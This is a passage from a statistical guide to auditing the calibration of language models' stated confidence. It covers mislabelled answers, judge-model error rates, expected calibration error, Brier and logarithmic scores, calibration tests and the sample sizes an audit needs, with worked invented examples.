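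Something similar may have happened in the biography part of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidences. Sonnet marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked these by hand and moved 15 of them to "supported" or "insufficient". The final count was 83 supported, five contradicted and 12 insufficient.

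Dropping the undecided claims assumes that they are correct as often as the others, which is doubtful when obscure claims are harder to check and easier to get wrong. It is more honest to calculate the result twice, first counting them all as correct and then all as incorrect. Of the 88 biography claims with a verdict, 94% were correct, and their average confidence was about 91%, so DeepSeek looks underconfident by three points. Over all 100 claims, the share correct could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. If the 12 undecided claims had the same average confidence as the rest, DeepSeek could be anywhere from eight points overconfident to four points underconfident, so the audit doesn't show which way its confidence is off.

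Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, derive bounds of this kind for unchecked outputs and note that they are not confidence intervals. The bounds cover only the uncertainty about whether the sampled claims are correct, and sampling error is additional. If the bounds are too wide to be useful, the auditor has to work further on the undecided claims, because sampling more claims of the same kind won't narrow the bounds.

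### How wrong labels imitate overconfidence

Labels are sometimes wrong even when they look certain. In the trivia part of the September 2026 study, software compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. It rejected "Hazell" because the list had "James Hazell", and it rejected a correct answer of eight Grand Slam titles for Jimmy Connors because the listed answer was ten. Every confident answer wrongly rejected this way looked like overconfidence. Correcting such cases raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy by four points and Sonnet's by three. The researchers also dropped a disputed question about the origin of French fries, which left the models at 91% and 92% accuracy.

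The distortion can be much larger. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had people judge 141 answers from two models, and 115 were correct. Exact matching against the accepted answers rejected 48 of those 115. This lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 48%, which would have made a perfectly calibrated system look overconfident by 34 points.

Feng and colleagues also used the exact-match labels to choose a method for adjusting the models' confidence. Under a rule that shows users only answers above 80% confidence, the chosen adjustments withheld 57 more correct answers in every 100 but only eight more wrong ones. In a repeat on new questions, the loss on their main measure was much smaller and may have been due to chance. *IntroConformal* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that withholds doubtful claims about images. When 15% of the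 labels used to set its threshold were randomly flipped, the system abstained 77% of the time instead of 25%.

Small error rates matter most for claims made at high confidence. Suppose a system is right 99% of the time at 99% confidence, and whoever labels its claims makes 3% errors in both directions. The labeller accepts 97% of the correct claims and 3% of the incorrect ones, so the share of claims it accepts is

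0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.9606

The system is perfectly calibrated, but it appears to be right 96.06% of the time and overconfident by almost three points. Its apparent error rate is nearly four times the real one.

An auditor who knows the labeller's error rates can undo this. Let θ be the true accuracy and *q* the observed acceptance rate. The *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of correct claims that the labeller accepts, and the *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of incorrect claims that it accepts. Accepted claims are of two kinds, correct and incorrect, so

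*q* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives *q* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)θ, and therefore

θ = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example this is (0.9606 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.9306 / 0.94 = 0.99, the true accuracy. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the same formula in terms of specificity, which is 1 − *f*.

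Labelling errors that are equally common in both directions pull every measured accuracy towards 50%. At 20% confidence, a calibrated system would appear to be right 21.8% of the time, which would make it look slightly underconfident. The auditor should therefore correct each confidence level separately. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that this is feasible because wrong labels change the measured accuracy of a group of claims but not its average confidence, so the auditor needs only each group's average error rate and doesn't have to find out which labels are wrong.

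At high confidence, however, a small error in the estimated sensitivity can change the corrected accuracy substantially. If the auditor in the example had put the sensitivity at 98% instead of 97%, the corrected accuracy would be 98.0%, doubling the system's estimated error rate. At 96% it would be 100.1%, which is impossible. Estimating a sensitivity of 97% to within one point takes about 1,100 claims already known to be correct. The false-positive rate matters much less here because so few of the claims are wrong.

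Wrong labels can also hide overconfidence. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge model that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect in an AI system handling transactions. Suppose a similar judge caught a fifth of a system's false claims and accepted all its true ones. If the system was 95% confident in its claims but only 80% of them were true, the judge would label 96% of them correct, and 15 points of overconfidence would look like one point of underconfidence.

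Human labels need the same scrutiny. In a later part of Feng and colleagues' study, two annotators disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, and a third person had to decide. *PaperRepro* (2026) found problems, including wrong labels, in 13 of the 112 entries in a benchmark on reproducing social science papers. Choi and colleagues show that the same correction works for people if their error rates are known, but those rates can't be estimated from one unverified human label per claim. If a second person labels part of the sample, the results show how often the two labelers disagree, but not how often they make the same mistake.

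### Whether a judge model saves work

Judge models are reliable when they are given the correct answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), these judges agreed with a human 98% to 100% of the time, depending on the type of question. Judging is harder when an answer is correct but incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge and human raters agreed on 88% of GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The judge accepted 62.1% of the answers and the humans accepted 72.0%, largely because the judge rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but underspecified. The judge's sensitivity was 85% and its false-positive rate was 3.2%. With those rates, the formula corrects 62.1% to 72.0%, as it must when the rates come from the same answers. Without the correction, GPT-4o would appear about ten points more overconfident.

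Measuring a judge's error rates still requires human labels, so a judge saves work only if measuring them takes fewer labels than checking the claims directly. Choi and colleagues tested this in October 2026. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven without seeing the answer key, which made 56 pairs. The judge saved human labels in 6 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images.

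A judge's high accuracy can be misleading. If a system is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts all its answers is 80% accurate but provides no information. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5, only slightly better than the 80.5% it would have scored by accepting every answer. Using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, where direct checking would have needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge. A judge's usefulness depends on the difference between its sensitivity and its false-positive rate. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 84% of correct answers but also 40% of incorrect ones.

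Even these results favour the judges, because the calculation ignores the work of finding enough incorrect claims to measure the false-positive rate. Choi and colleagues' formula also implies that a judge's value depends on how many of the claims are correct. Using a judge that mislabels 3% of correct claims and 3% of incorrect ones would take less than a sixth as many human labels as direct checking if 70% of the claims were correct, but more than three times as many if 99% were.

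Using a judge's error rates from one system to correct its results on another is risky. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two small models' answers to biology questions. The difference between the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In one comparison, a correction that used the same rates for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

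In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ performed better. It estimates accuracy from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate. In an invented example, people check 500 random claims from a sample of 10,000 and find 90% correct. The judge accepts 88% of those 500 but 86% of all 10,000, which suggests that the 500 were slightly easier than average. If the judge's verdicts get a weight of one half, the estimate falls by one percentage point to 89%. The method sets this weight according to how well the judge's verdicts track the human labels, so a useless judge has almost no effect.

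### Checking only the doubtful claims

Because checking claims takes a lot of work, an auditor may want to concentrate on those the system was unsure about. This causes *verification bias*, a problem known from medicine, where doctors may follow up only patients with suspicious test results.

Suppose a system makes 800 claims at 95% confidence and gets 720 right, and makes 200 claims at 60% confidence and gets 120 right. An auditor who checks only the 60% claims will find perfect calibration and miss the five points of overconfidence on the other 800. Based on those checks alone, the share of all 1,000 claims that are correct could be anywhere from 12% to 92%.

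Adding a few confident claims helps only if the auditor weights them properly. Suppose the auditor also checks 50 of the 800 at random and finds 45 correct. Each of the 50 represents 16 claims, and weighting them accordingly gives 84% correct against an average confidence of 88%, a gap of four points. The raw total is 165 correct out of 250, or 66%, against an average confidence of 67%, so an auditor who ignored the weights would think the system was almost perfectly calibrated.

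Feng and colleagues used this approach to test a new automatic grader on 998 answers. They had people label all 167 answers where the grader disagreed with any of three judge models, plus a random 233 of the remaining 831, and gave each of the 233 a weight of about 3.6. Weighting works only if every claim had some known chance of selection. It can't correct a sample of users' complaints, because nobody knows how likely a given error was to prompt a complaint.

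The same bias can enter when an auditor corrects labels. In both parts of *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, the researchers inspected only the apparent errors by hand, so their corrections could raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. An incorrect answer that matched a mistake in the answer key would have stayed marked as correct. Also inspecting a random sample of the accepted answers would have shown how often that happened.

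## Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

With a stated confidence and a label for every sampled claim, the auditor can compare the two. Take an invented audit of 400 claims in which the system only ever stated 60%, 80% or 95% confidence:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 52 | 52% | 8 points |
| 80% | 100 | 74 | 74% | 6 points |
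| 95% | 200 | 182 | 91% | 4 points |
| All (average 82.5%) | 400 | 308 | 77% | 5.5 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots this table, with stated confidence along the bottom and the share correct up the side. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Here the three points lie below it, at 52%, 74% and 91%, so the system was overconfident at every level. They also rise from left to right, so its more confident claims were correct more often.

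The diagram should show how many claims lie behind each point, because the largest gap isn't always the strongest evidence of miscalibration. If the system were calibrated at 60%, the share correct among 100 claims would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points, so the 8-point gap is 1.6 standard deviations. At 95%, with 200 claims, the standard deviation is 1.5 points, so the 4-point gap is 2.6 standard deviations. The smaller gap also matters to users, who were told to expect errors in 5% of those claims and got them in 9%.

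### Overconfidence and expected calibration error

Over all 400 claims, the system's overconfidence is 82.5% − 77% = 5.5 points. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) instead takes the size of the gap in each group, ignoring its direction, and averages these sizes in proportion to the number of claims:

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>g</sub>/*n*) |*a*<sub>g</sub> − *c*<sub>g</sub>| = 0.25 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.055

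where group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> of the *n* claims, a confidence of *c*<sub>g</sub> and a share correct of *a*<sub>g</sub>.

ECE and overconfidence are equal here because the system is overconfident at all three confidence levels. If 68 of the claims made at 60% confidence had been correct instead of 52, the system would be underconfident by 8 points at that level. The ECE would still be 5.5 points, but overconfidence would fall to 1.5 because the gaps partly cancel. ECE can never be smaller than the overall gap. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) suggests reporting the overconfident and underconfident parts of ECE separately. In the altered data these are 3.5 and 2 points, so their sum is the ECE of 5.5 and their difference is the overconfidence of 1.5.

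Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the averages of real systems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found average confidence of 88% against 79% accuracy. In one test, models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how confident they were that the guess was within a certain number of years. OpenAI's o3 had an average confidence of 54.1% and an accuracy of 54.2%, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.9 points. Luck in the outcomes can't explain the difference, because the researchers took the true probabilities from US life tables. Models in this test tended to be too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones.

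### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct claim as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. At 60% confidence, each correct claim adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the total and each incorrect one adds 0.6² = 0.36, and the 100 claims average 0.2560. The 80% claims average 0.1960 and the 95% claims 0.0835. Weighting these averages by the number of claims gives an overall score of 0.1548.

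That number is hard to interpret until the auditor splits it up. In a group with confidence *c* and share correct *a*, the average cost is

*a*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *a*)*c*² = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The term (*c* − *a*)² is the squared calibration gap. The term *a*(1 − *a*) is the variance of the outcomes within the group, which would remain even if the confidence were exactly right. The variance of all the outcomes together is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate, and it equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them. Substituting this gives the split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

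Brier score = Σ(*n*<sub>g</sub>/*n*)(*c*<sub>g</sub> − *a*<sub>g</sub>)² − Σ(*n*<sub>g</sub>/*n*)(*a*<sub>g</sub> − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

For the invented data, up to rounding, this is

0.1548 = 0.0033 − 0.0257 + 0.1771

The 0.0033 is the *calibration error*. Like ECE, it averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but it squares them first, so large gaps get more weight. The score would improve by this amount if the system relabelled its three confidence levels as 52%, 74% and 91%, with no new information about the claims.

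The 0.0257 is the *resolution*, which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the base rate of 77%. A system that stated 77% for every claim would have an ECE of zero but no resolution, and its Brier score would be 0.1771. The overconfident system in the example has a better score because its confidence helps users tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

The 0.1771 is the *uncertainty*, which depends only on the base rate and is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims are correct. A weather forecaster can't change how often it rains, but a language model's claims are its own answers, so a more accurate model has a higher base rate and usually a smaller uncertainty term. Easier questions have the same effect. A system that assigns 95% confidence to every claim and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475, far better than 0.1548, although users can't tell from its confidence which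 claims to doubt. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between systems that answered the same questions.

The split also doesn't show why uncertainty remains. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that a large squared error can mean either that the events were inherently unpredictable or that the system lacked the information to predict them. Claims with the same stated confidence may also differ in their chances of being correct, and none of the three terms isolates this *grouping loss*.

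Auditors should check which version of the Brier score a report uses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), an audit of models that choose between listed options, sums the squared errors over all the options. With two options, this gives exactly twice the score used here.

### The logarithmic score

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between degrees of near-certainty. The penalty for an incorrect claim is 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.9998 at 99.99%. The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened. It gives the same two errors penalties of 4.6 and 9.2. For the invented data, it averages 0.480, compared with 0.539 for a system that always states 77%.

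The logarithmic score suits an audit in which confident errors are the main worry, but a single incorrect claim at 100% makes it infinite. Rounding alone can cause this. One of the models Brom audited is available only through an interface that rounds probabilities to the nearest percent, so 99.6% becomes 100%. The auditor should decide beforehand how to score such claims, for example by treating 100% as 99.5%, and should report how many claims the rule affected.

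Both scores are *strictly proper*, meaning that a system gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. ECE is not, as the system that always reports 77% shows.

### The calibration intercept and slope

Another approach is to fit a line relating confidence to accuracy, a method that goes back to the statistician David Cox in 1958. The line is straight on the scale of log-odds, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)):

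ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β ln(*c*/(1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the stated confidence and *p* the probability that the claim is correct. A calibrated system has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means the system's confidences are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%.

For the invented data, the best fit has an intercept of −0.24 and a slope of 0.88. It predicts accuracies of 53%, 73% and 91%, close to the observed ones. But the standard error of the slope is 0.13, so the data are also consistent with a slope of 1. If the auditor fixes the slope at 1, the intercept becomes −0.41, with a standard error of 0.13. The odds that a claim is correct are then about two-thirds of the odds the system stated. The data are therefore good evidence that the system is overconfident in general, but not that its overconfidence grows as its stated confidence rises.

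An intercept and a slope can only describe a simple pattern of miscalibration. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which accuracy swung above and below the stated confidence many times across the scale. A test of the intercept and slope often missed this, even with 10,000 observations.

### How ECE misleads

The invented system used only three levels of confidence, so its claims were easy to group. Claims from many chat models are almost as easy to group because the models usually give round numbers. Five of the six that Michael and colleagues tested did so at least 99% of the time when predicting lifespans. Token probabilities, however, can take almost any value, so two claims rarely share one. The auditor then has to group claims into ranges called *bins*, and the choice of bins affects the ECE.

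Random noise pushes ECE upwards, because a chance gap counts as an error whether it is positive or negative. Suppose 500 claims fall equally into ten bins and the variance of the outcomes is about 0.16 in each, as it is when 80% are correct. For a perfectly calibrated system, the gap in a bin of 50 claims has a standard deviation of √(0.16/50) = 0.057. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation, so the expected ECE is

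0.80 × 0.057 ≈ 0.045

A perfectly calibrated system would appear to be off by an average of 4.5 points with 10 bins, 6.4 with 20 and 3.2 with five. This bias is proportional to the square root of the ratio of bins to claims, so two systems' expected calibration errors (ECEs) are comparable only if they were computed with the same number of bins and the same number of claims.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that this bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. It can also lead to bad decisions. When they used the standard ECE to choose among three methods of correcting the confidence of ten image classifiers, they chose the best method for only three classifiers. With their alternative measure, they chose the best method for seven. That measure uses bins with equal numbers of claims and adds bins as long as accuracy rises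 from each bin to the next.

Bins with equal numbers of claims also gave less biased estimates than the usual bins of equal width. If most claims have confidence above 90%, equal-width binning puts nearly all of them in one bin and spreads the few remaining claims across the others.

Wide bins cause the opposite problem, because overconfidence and underconfidence inside a bin can cancel. Suppose a bin from 90% to 100% contains 100 claims at 91% confidence, of which 99 are correct, and 100 claims at 99% confidence, of which 91 are correct. The average confidence and the share correct are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. Grouped by exact confidence, the same claims have an ECE of 8 points. A user who relied only on the 99% claims would encounter nine errors instead of the expected one. Putting every claim into one bin reduces ECE to the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy.

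Narrow bins tend to exaggerate the error and wide ones tend to hide it, and no choice of bins avoids both problems. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with different bins. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) used between 5 and 50 bins and found the same ranking of models each time. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of AI content moderators, also found that its ranking stayed the same with equal-count bins. But a stable ranking doesn't mean that the ECE values are right, since the same bias can affect every model.

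Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error by learning a correction to the confidences from four-fifths of the data, then measuring how much it improves the score on the remaining fifth. They repeat this until every fifth has been held out. A bad correction can't create an apparent calibration error on average, because it wouldn't improve the score on unseen data. In their tests with known true errors, most methods that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of cases. Versions of the new method did so in 13% to 34% of cases, and usually erred by underestimating it. For yes-or-no outcomes, plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default version of the new method, so a small audit loses little by using the simpler method.

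Even a well-estimated average can hide a large gap at one level of confidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) therefore also reports the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin. When Claude 4.5 Opus filled in missing parts of proofs, the gap was 5 points at its highest level of confidence, but 22 points at the level where the gap was largest. In the invented audit, the maximum is 8 points, at 60% confidence. This measure is even more sensitive to noise than ECE, because the bin with the largest gap often has few claims.

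### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Testing whether a calibration gap exists is different from estimating its size. The test assumes that the system is perfectly calibrated, so an auditor can simulate what the audit would have found if that were true. Gopalan and Hu describe calibration in the same way, saying that if a system is calibrated, nobody who sees only confidences and outcomes could tell the real outcomes from ones drawn at random using its stated probabilities.

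The simulation has four steps:

1. Keep the stated confidences exactly as they are.
2. Label each claim correct at random, with a probability equal to its stated confidence.
3. Calculate the ECE of the simulated labels, using the same bins as in the audit.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

For the invented data, the simulated ECE would average about 2.4 points and would reach 5.5 points only about 0.8% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Testing the overall gap is simpler and gives slightly stronger evidence here. A calibrated system would average 330 correct answers on the 400 claims, with a standard deviation of 7, and this one got 308. Both calculations assume that the claims are independent, unlike the hundred mergers that depended on one court ruling.

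When a system uses only a few levels of confidence, Lee and colleagues recommend testing each level with the exact binomial distribution. If the invented system were calibrated, the probability of results at least this bad would be 6.4% at the 60% level, 8.7% at the 80% level and 1.2% at the 95% level. With three tests, a common rule lowers the usual 5% threshold to 1.7% for each, so only the 95% level fails.

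*T-Cal* tests the calibration of continuous confidences and avoids two weaknesses of ordinary ECE. First, it subtracts from the squared gap in each bin the amount that chance contributes on average. In the invented audit, that amount is the sum of the three groups' Brier scores divided by the 400 claims, or 0.0013. Subtracting it from the calibration error of 0.0033 leaves 0.0020, so about 40% of the apparent error was probably noise. Second, T-Cal doesn't depend on one choice of bins. It tries 2 bins, then 4, 8 and so on, simulates calibrated outcomes for each choice, and rejects calibration if any choice gives too large a result. The threshold for each is stricter to allow for the number of attempts.

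The test can pass a model with a higher ECE and fail one with a lower ECE. Lee and colleagues applied two different corrections to the confidences of MobileNet-v2, an image classifier, and tested each on the same 8,000 images. The version with an ECE of 1.69% failed, and the version with an ECE of 1.76% passed. They emphasize a larger reversal in another classifier, ResNet 56, where a version at 1.84% passed and one at 1.57% failed. The MobileNet-v2 result is the cleaner comparison, though, because the two ResNet 56 versions went through different tests, as one produced only a limited set of values.

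A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues proved that if accuracy can swing up and down arbitrarily fast as confidence changes, no test can reliably detect miscalibration, however many claims it uses. T-Cal therefore relies on accuracy changing reasonably smoothly with confidence. A failure doesn't necessarily matter in practice, because a large enough audit will detect gaps too small to affect anyone. The auditor should always report the estimated size of the gap next to the test result.

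### Measures that avoid bins

Some newer measures quantify how much the stated confidences would have to change for the system to be calibrated. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) introduced the *distance from calibration*, the smallest average change that would achieve this. In the invented audit, changing the three levels to 52%, 74% and 91% gives a distance of 5.5 points, because a smaller average change couldn't lower the average confidence from 82.5% to 77%, as calibration requires.

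Auditors can approximate this distance with the *smooth calibration error*. To calculate it, they give each claim a weight between −1 and 1 based on its confidence, average the weighted differences between outcomes and confidences, and choose the weights that make this average as large as possible. Claims with similar confidence must have similar weights, so the measure needs no bins. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) gives a fast way to calculate it and proves that tests based on binned versions of ECE need more data to detect an error of the same size.

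However, a measure that ignores tiny differences in confidence can miss errors that matter to users. In an example adapted from *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025), a system makes 300 claims at 74.9% confidence, all correct, and 100 claims at 75.1%, all incorrect. Changing every confidence to 75% would make the system perfectly calibrated, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.1 points. Its ECE, grouped by exact confidence, is 37.6 points. A user who acts on every claim with at least 75% confidence would act on all the incorrect claims and none of the correct ones.

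A real system is unlikely to be this extreme, but people often use a round number as a cutoff, and a system's confidences may well cluster on both sides of it. Rossellini and colleagues propose the *cutoff calibration error*. Within each range of confidence, it multiplies the gap between average confidence and share correct by the fraction of all claims in that range, then takes the largest result over all possible ranges. It is 18.8 points in the example, so it detects the problem. It can also be estimated reliably from a sample, which is generally impossible for ECE with continuous confidences.

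If people act when confidence is above a threshold, adjusting the confidences without changing their order could reduce their average loss by at most twice the cutoff error, on a scale where the worst possible loss is 1. A low ECE gives a stronger guarantee that also covers changes to the order, but few people would want a rule such as acting at 40% confidence and not at 80%. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) looks for measures that give the stronger guarantee and can be estimated reliably.

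### Which measure to report

Gopalan and Hu list four things a good calibration measure should do: support decisions, be easy to estimate, change little when the confidences change little, and extend beyond yes-or-no outcomes. No known measure does all four, so the choice depends on what the audit is for.

| Question | Measure | Result for the invented audit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system too confident on average? | Overconfidence | 5.5 points |
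| How large are the gaps, whatever their direction? | ECE, with its average under perfect calibration | 5.5 points, against 2.4 |
| Could chance explain them? | Simulation, exact binomial tests or T-Cal | About 0.8% by simulation |
| Which of two systems gives better probabilities for the same questions? | Brier score with its three parts, or logarithmic score | 0.1548 or 0.480 |
| Would a simple adjustment correct the confidences? | Intercept and slope | −0.24 and 0.88 |
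| Is it safe to act above a cutoff? | Cutoff calibration error | 5.5 points |
| Would small changes in confidence restore calibration? | Distance from calibration | 5.5 points |

Four of these results are 5.5 points only because every gap in the invented data has the same direction. If 68 of the claims made at 60% confidence had been correct, overconfidence would be 1.5 points, the cutoff error 3.5 and the ECE 5.5. An auditor who chose the measure after seeing these results could make the system's error look more than three times larger or smaller. The audit plan should therefore name the main measure, the bins and the test before anyone sees the labels. The auditor should also publish the confidence and label of every checked claim, or at least the number of claims and correct claims at each confidence level, so that readers can calculate the other measures.

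## How many claims an audit needs

The number of claims an audit needs depends on whether the auditor wants to estimate the size of a calibration gap, detect a gap large enough to matter to users, or certify that errors are rarer than some limit. Each aim has its own formula for sample size, and a sample large enough for one aim can be far too small for another.

### Estimating, detecting and certifying

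To estimate a gap, the auditor needs the share correct in the sample to be close to the system's true accuracy at that level of confidence. If the true accuracy is *a* and the claims are independent, the share correct among *n* claims has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). A 95% interval, which covers the true value in about 95% of samples, extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side. For a margin of *w* on each side, the auditor therefore needs

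*n* = 1.96² *a*(1 − *a*) / *w*²

The auditor doesn't know *a* yet, but can use the stated confidence as a first estimate. If that is 90%, a margin of three points takes 385 claims and a margin of one point takes 3,458. Overall averages also need large samples. The invented audit of 400 claims found 5.5 points of overconfidence with a margin of about 3.8 points, and narrowing the margin to one point would take about 5,800 claims.

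Detecting a gap involves two risks. The audit may fail a calibrated system, which auditors usually allow 5% of the time, or it may pass a miscalibrated one. The *power* of the test is its chance of catching a gap of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. Suppose the stated confidence is *c* and the auditor wants to catch a true accuracy of *a*. A calibrated system's share correct lands more than 1.96√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n*) from *c* only 5% of the time, so the auditor fails any system outside that range. For 80% power, *a* has to lie beyond the edge of the range by another 0.84 standard deviations, this time calculated from *a*. The gap must cover both distances, which gives

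*n* = [1.96√(*c*(1 − *c*)) + 0.84√(*a*(1 − *a*))]² / (*c* − *a*)²

If a system states 90% confidence but is right 85% of the time, the numerator is (0.588 + 0.300)² ≈ 0.79. Dividing by 0.05² shows that the audit needs 316 claims, all made at 90% confidence.

For a system that states 99% confidence but is right 98% of the time, the formula gives about 980 claims, which is too few. The formula assumes that the number of errors follows a bell curve, but a calibrated system would make only about ten errors, and the distribution of such a small count is lopsided and moves in whole-number steps. Under the exact binomial distribution, a calibrated system would make 16 or more errors in 980 claims about 4% of the time. A two-sided 5% test allows only 2.5% on each side, so the threshold for failing a system has to be 17 errors. A system with 98% accuracy makes that many only 75% of the time. Reaching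 80% power takes 1,125 claims, with a threshold of 19 errors.

To certify a limit, suppose the auditor checks *n* claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *u*, the chance of this would be (1 − *u*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *u*)

For *u* = 1% this is 299 claims. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which applies the formula to search systems, notes that it is the exact form of the "rule of three", *n* ≈ 3/*u*. If the auditor wants 95% confidence that ten such certificates all hold, each needs 528 claims.

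| Aim | Example | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 90% accuracy, within 3 points | 385 |
| Estimate | 90% accuracy, within 1 point | 3,458 |
| Detect | 85% accuracy behind a stated 90% | 316 |
| Detect | 98% accuracy behind a stated 99% | 1,125 (exact) |
| Certify | Error rate below 1%, no errors found | 299 |
| Certify | Error rate below 1%, one error found | 473 |

The certificate does not test calibration. A system that states 99% confidence and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it would get through 299 claims without an error only 5% of the time. Even a system with half that error rate would do so only 22% of the time. An auditor who expects a few errors should plan a larger sample that allows for them.

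### The information is in the errors

Auditing high-confidence claims takes many claims because almost all of them are correct, and each correct claim is very weak evidence about calibration. Among 1,125 claims, an auditor would expect about 11 errors if accuracy is 99% and about 22 if it is 98%.

The number of errors also limits how precisely an auditor can estimate the error rate. Estimating a low error rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 errors, which means checking about 1,000 claims if the rate is 10% and about 10,000 if it is 1%.

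The biography audit in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* was small, and only five of the 88 claims with a verdict were wrong. DeepSeek Flash was less confident on the wrong claims, averaging 83% compared with 92% on the correct ones, but the 83% is an average of just five claims. The true accuracy could plausibly be between 87% and 98%, so DeepSeek could be anywhere from four points overconfident to seven points underconfident, even before allowing for the undecided claims. The researchers rightly call the result descriptive.

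A test doesn't necessarily get harder as confidence rises. The next table compares two kinds of gap, again with 80% power. The last row uses exact calculations.

| Stated confidence | Claims to detect accuracy 5 points lower | Claims to detect twice the stated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 528 | 36 |
| 90% | 316 | 86 |
| 95% | 185 | 185 |
| 99% | 91 | 1,125 |

As confidence rises, a five-point gap becomes easier to detect, because the outcomes of near-certain claims vary less, but a doubling of the error rate becomes harder to detect, because it involves fewer errors. Which column matters depends on the user. Someone who loses the same amount with every error should care about the gap in points. But people often rely on 99% claims without checking them, and their process may be able to handle one error in a hundred but not two, so a doubling can matter to them even when the gap is only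 one point.

### Claims that share an answer

All these figures assume that the claims are independent. Claims from the same answer usually aren't, because one misunderstanding or bad source can spoil several of them. The standard correction, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965, is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims checked per answer, and ρ is the correlation between claims in the same answer, which is 0 if the claims are independent and 1 if they are all right or all wrong. Dividing the total number of claims by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent claims that would be equally informative.

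Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 claims, ten from each of 100 answers, and the within-answer correlation ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the effective sample is about 357 claims. Margins of error grow by the square root of the design effect, which makes them 67% wider than they would be if the claims were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a design effect of 1.5 widens them by more than a fifth.

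Checking more claims from the same answers soon adds little information. With 100 answers and a within-answer correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 500, however many claims are checked. Checking one claim from each of 357 answers would be as informative as checking 1,000 claims, ten from each of 100 answers. If finding and reading a new answer takes as much work as checking one claim, checking two claims per answer is most efficient at this correlation.

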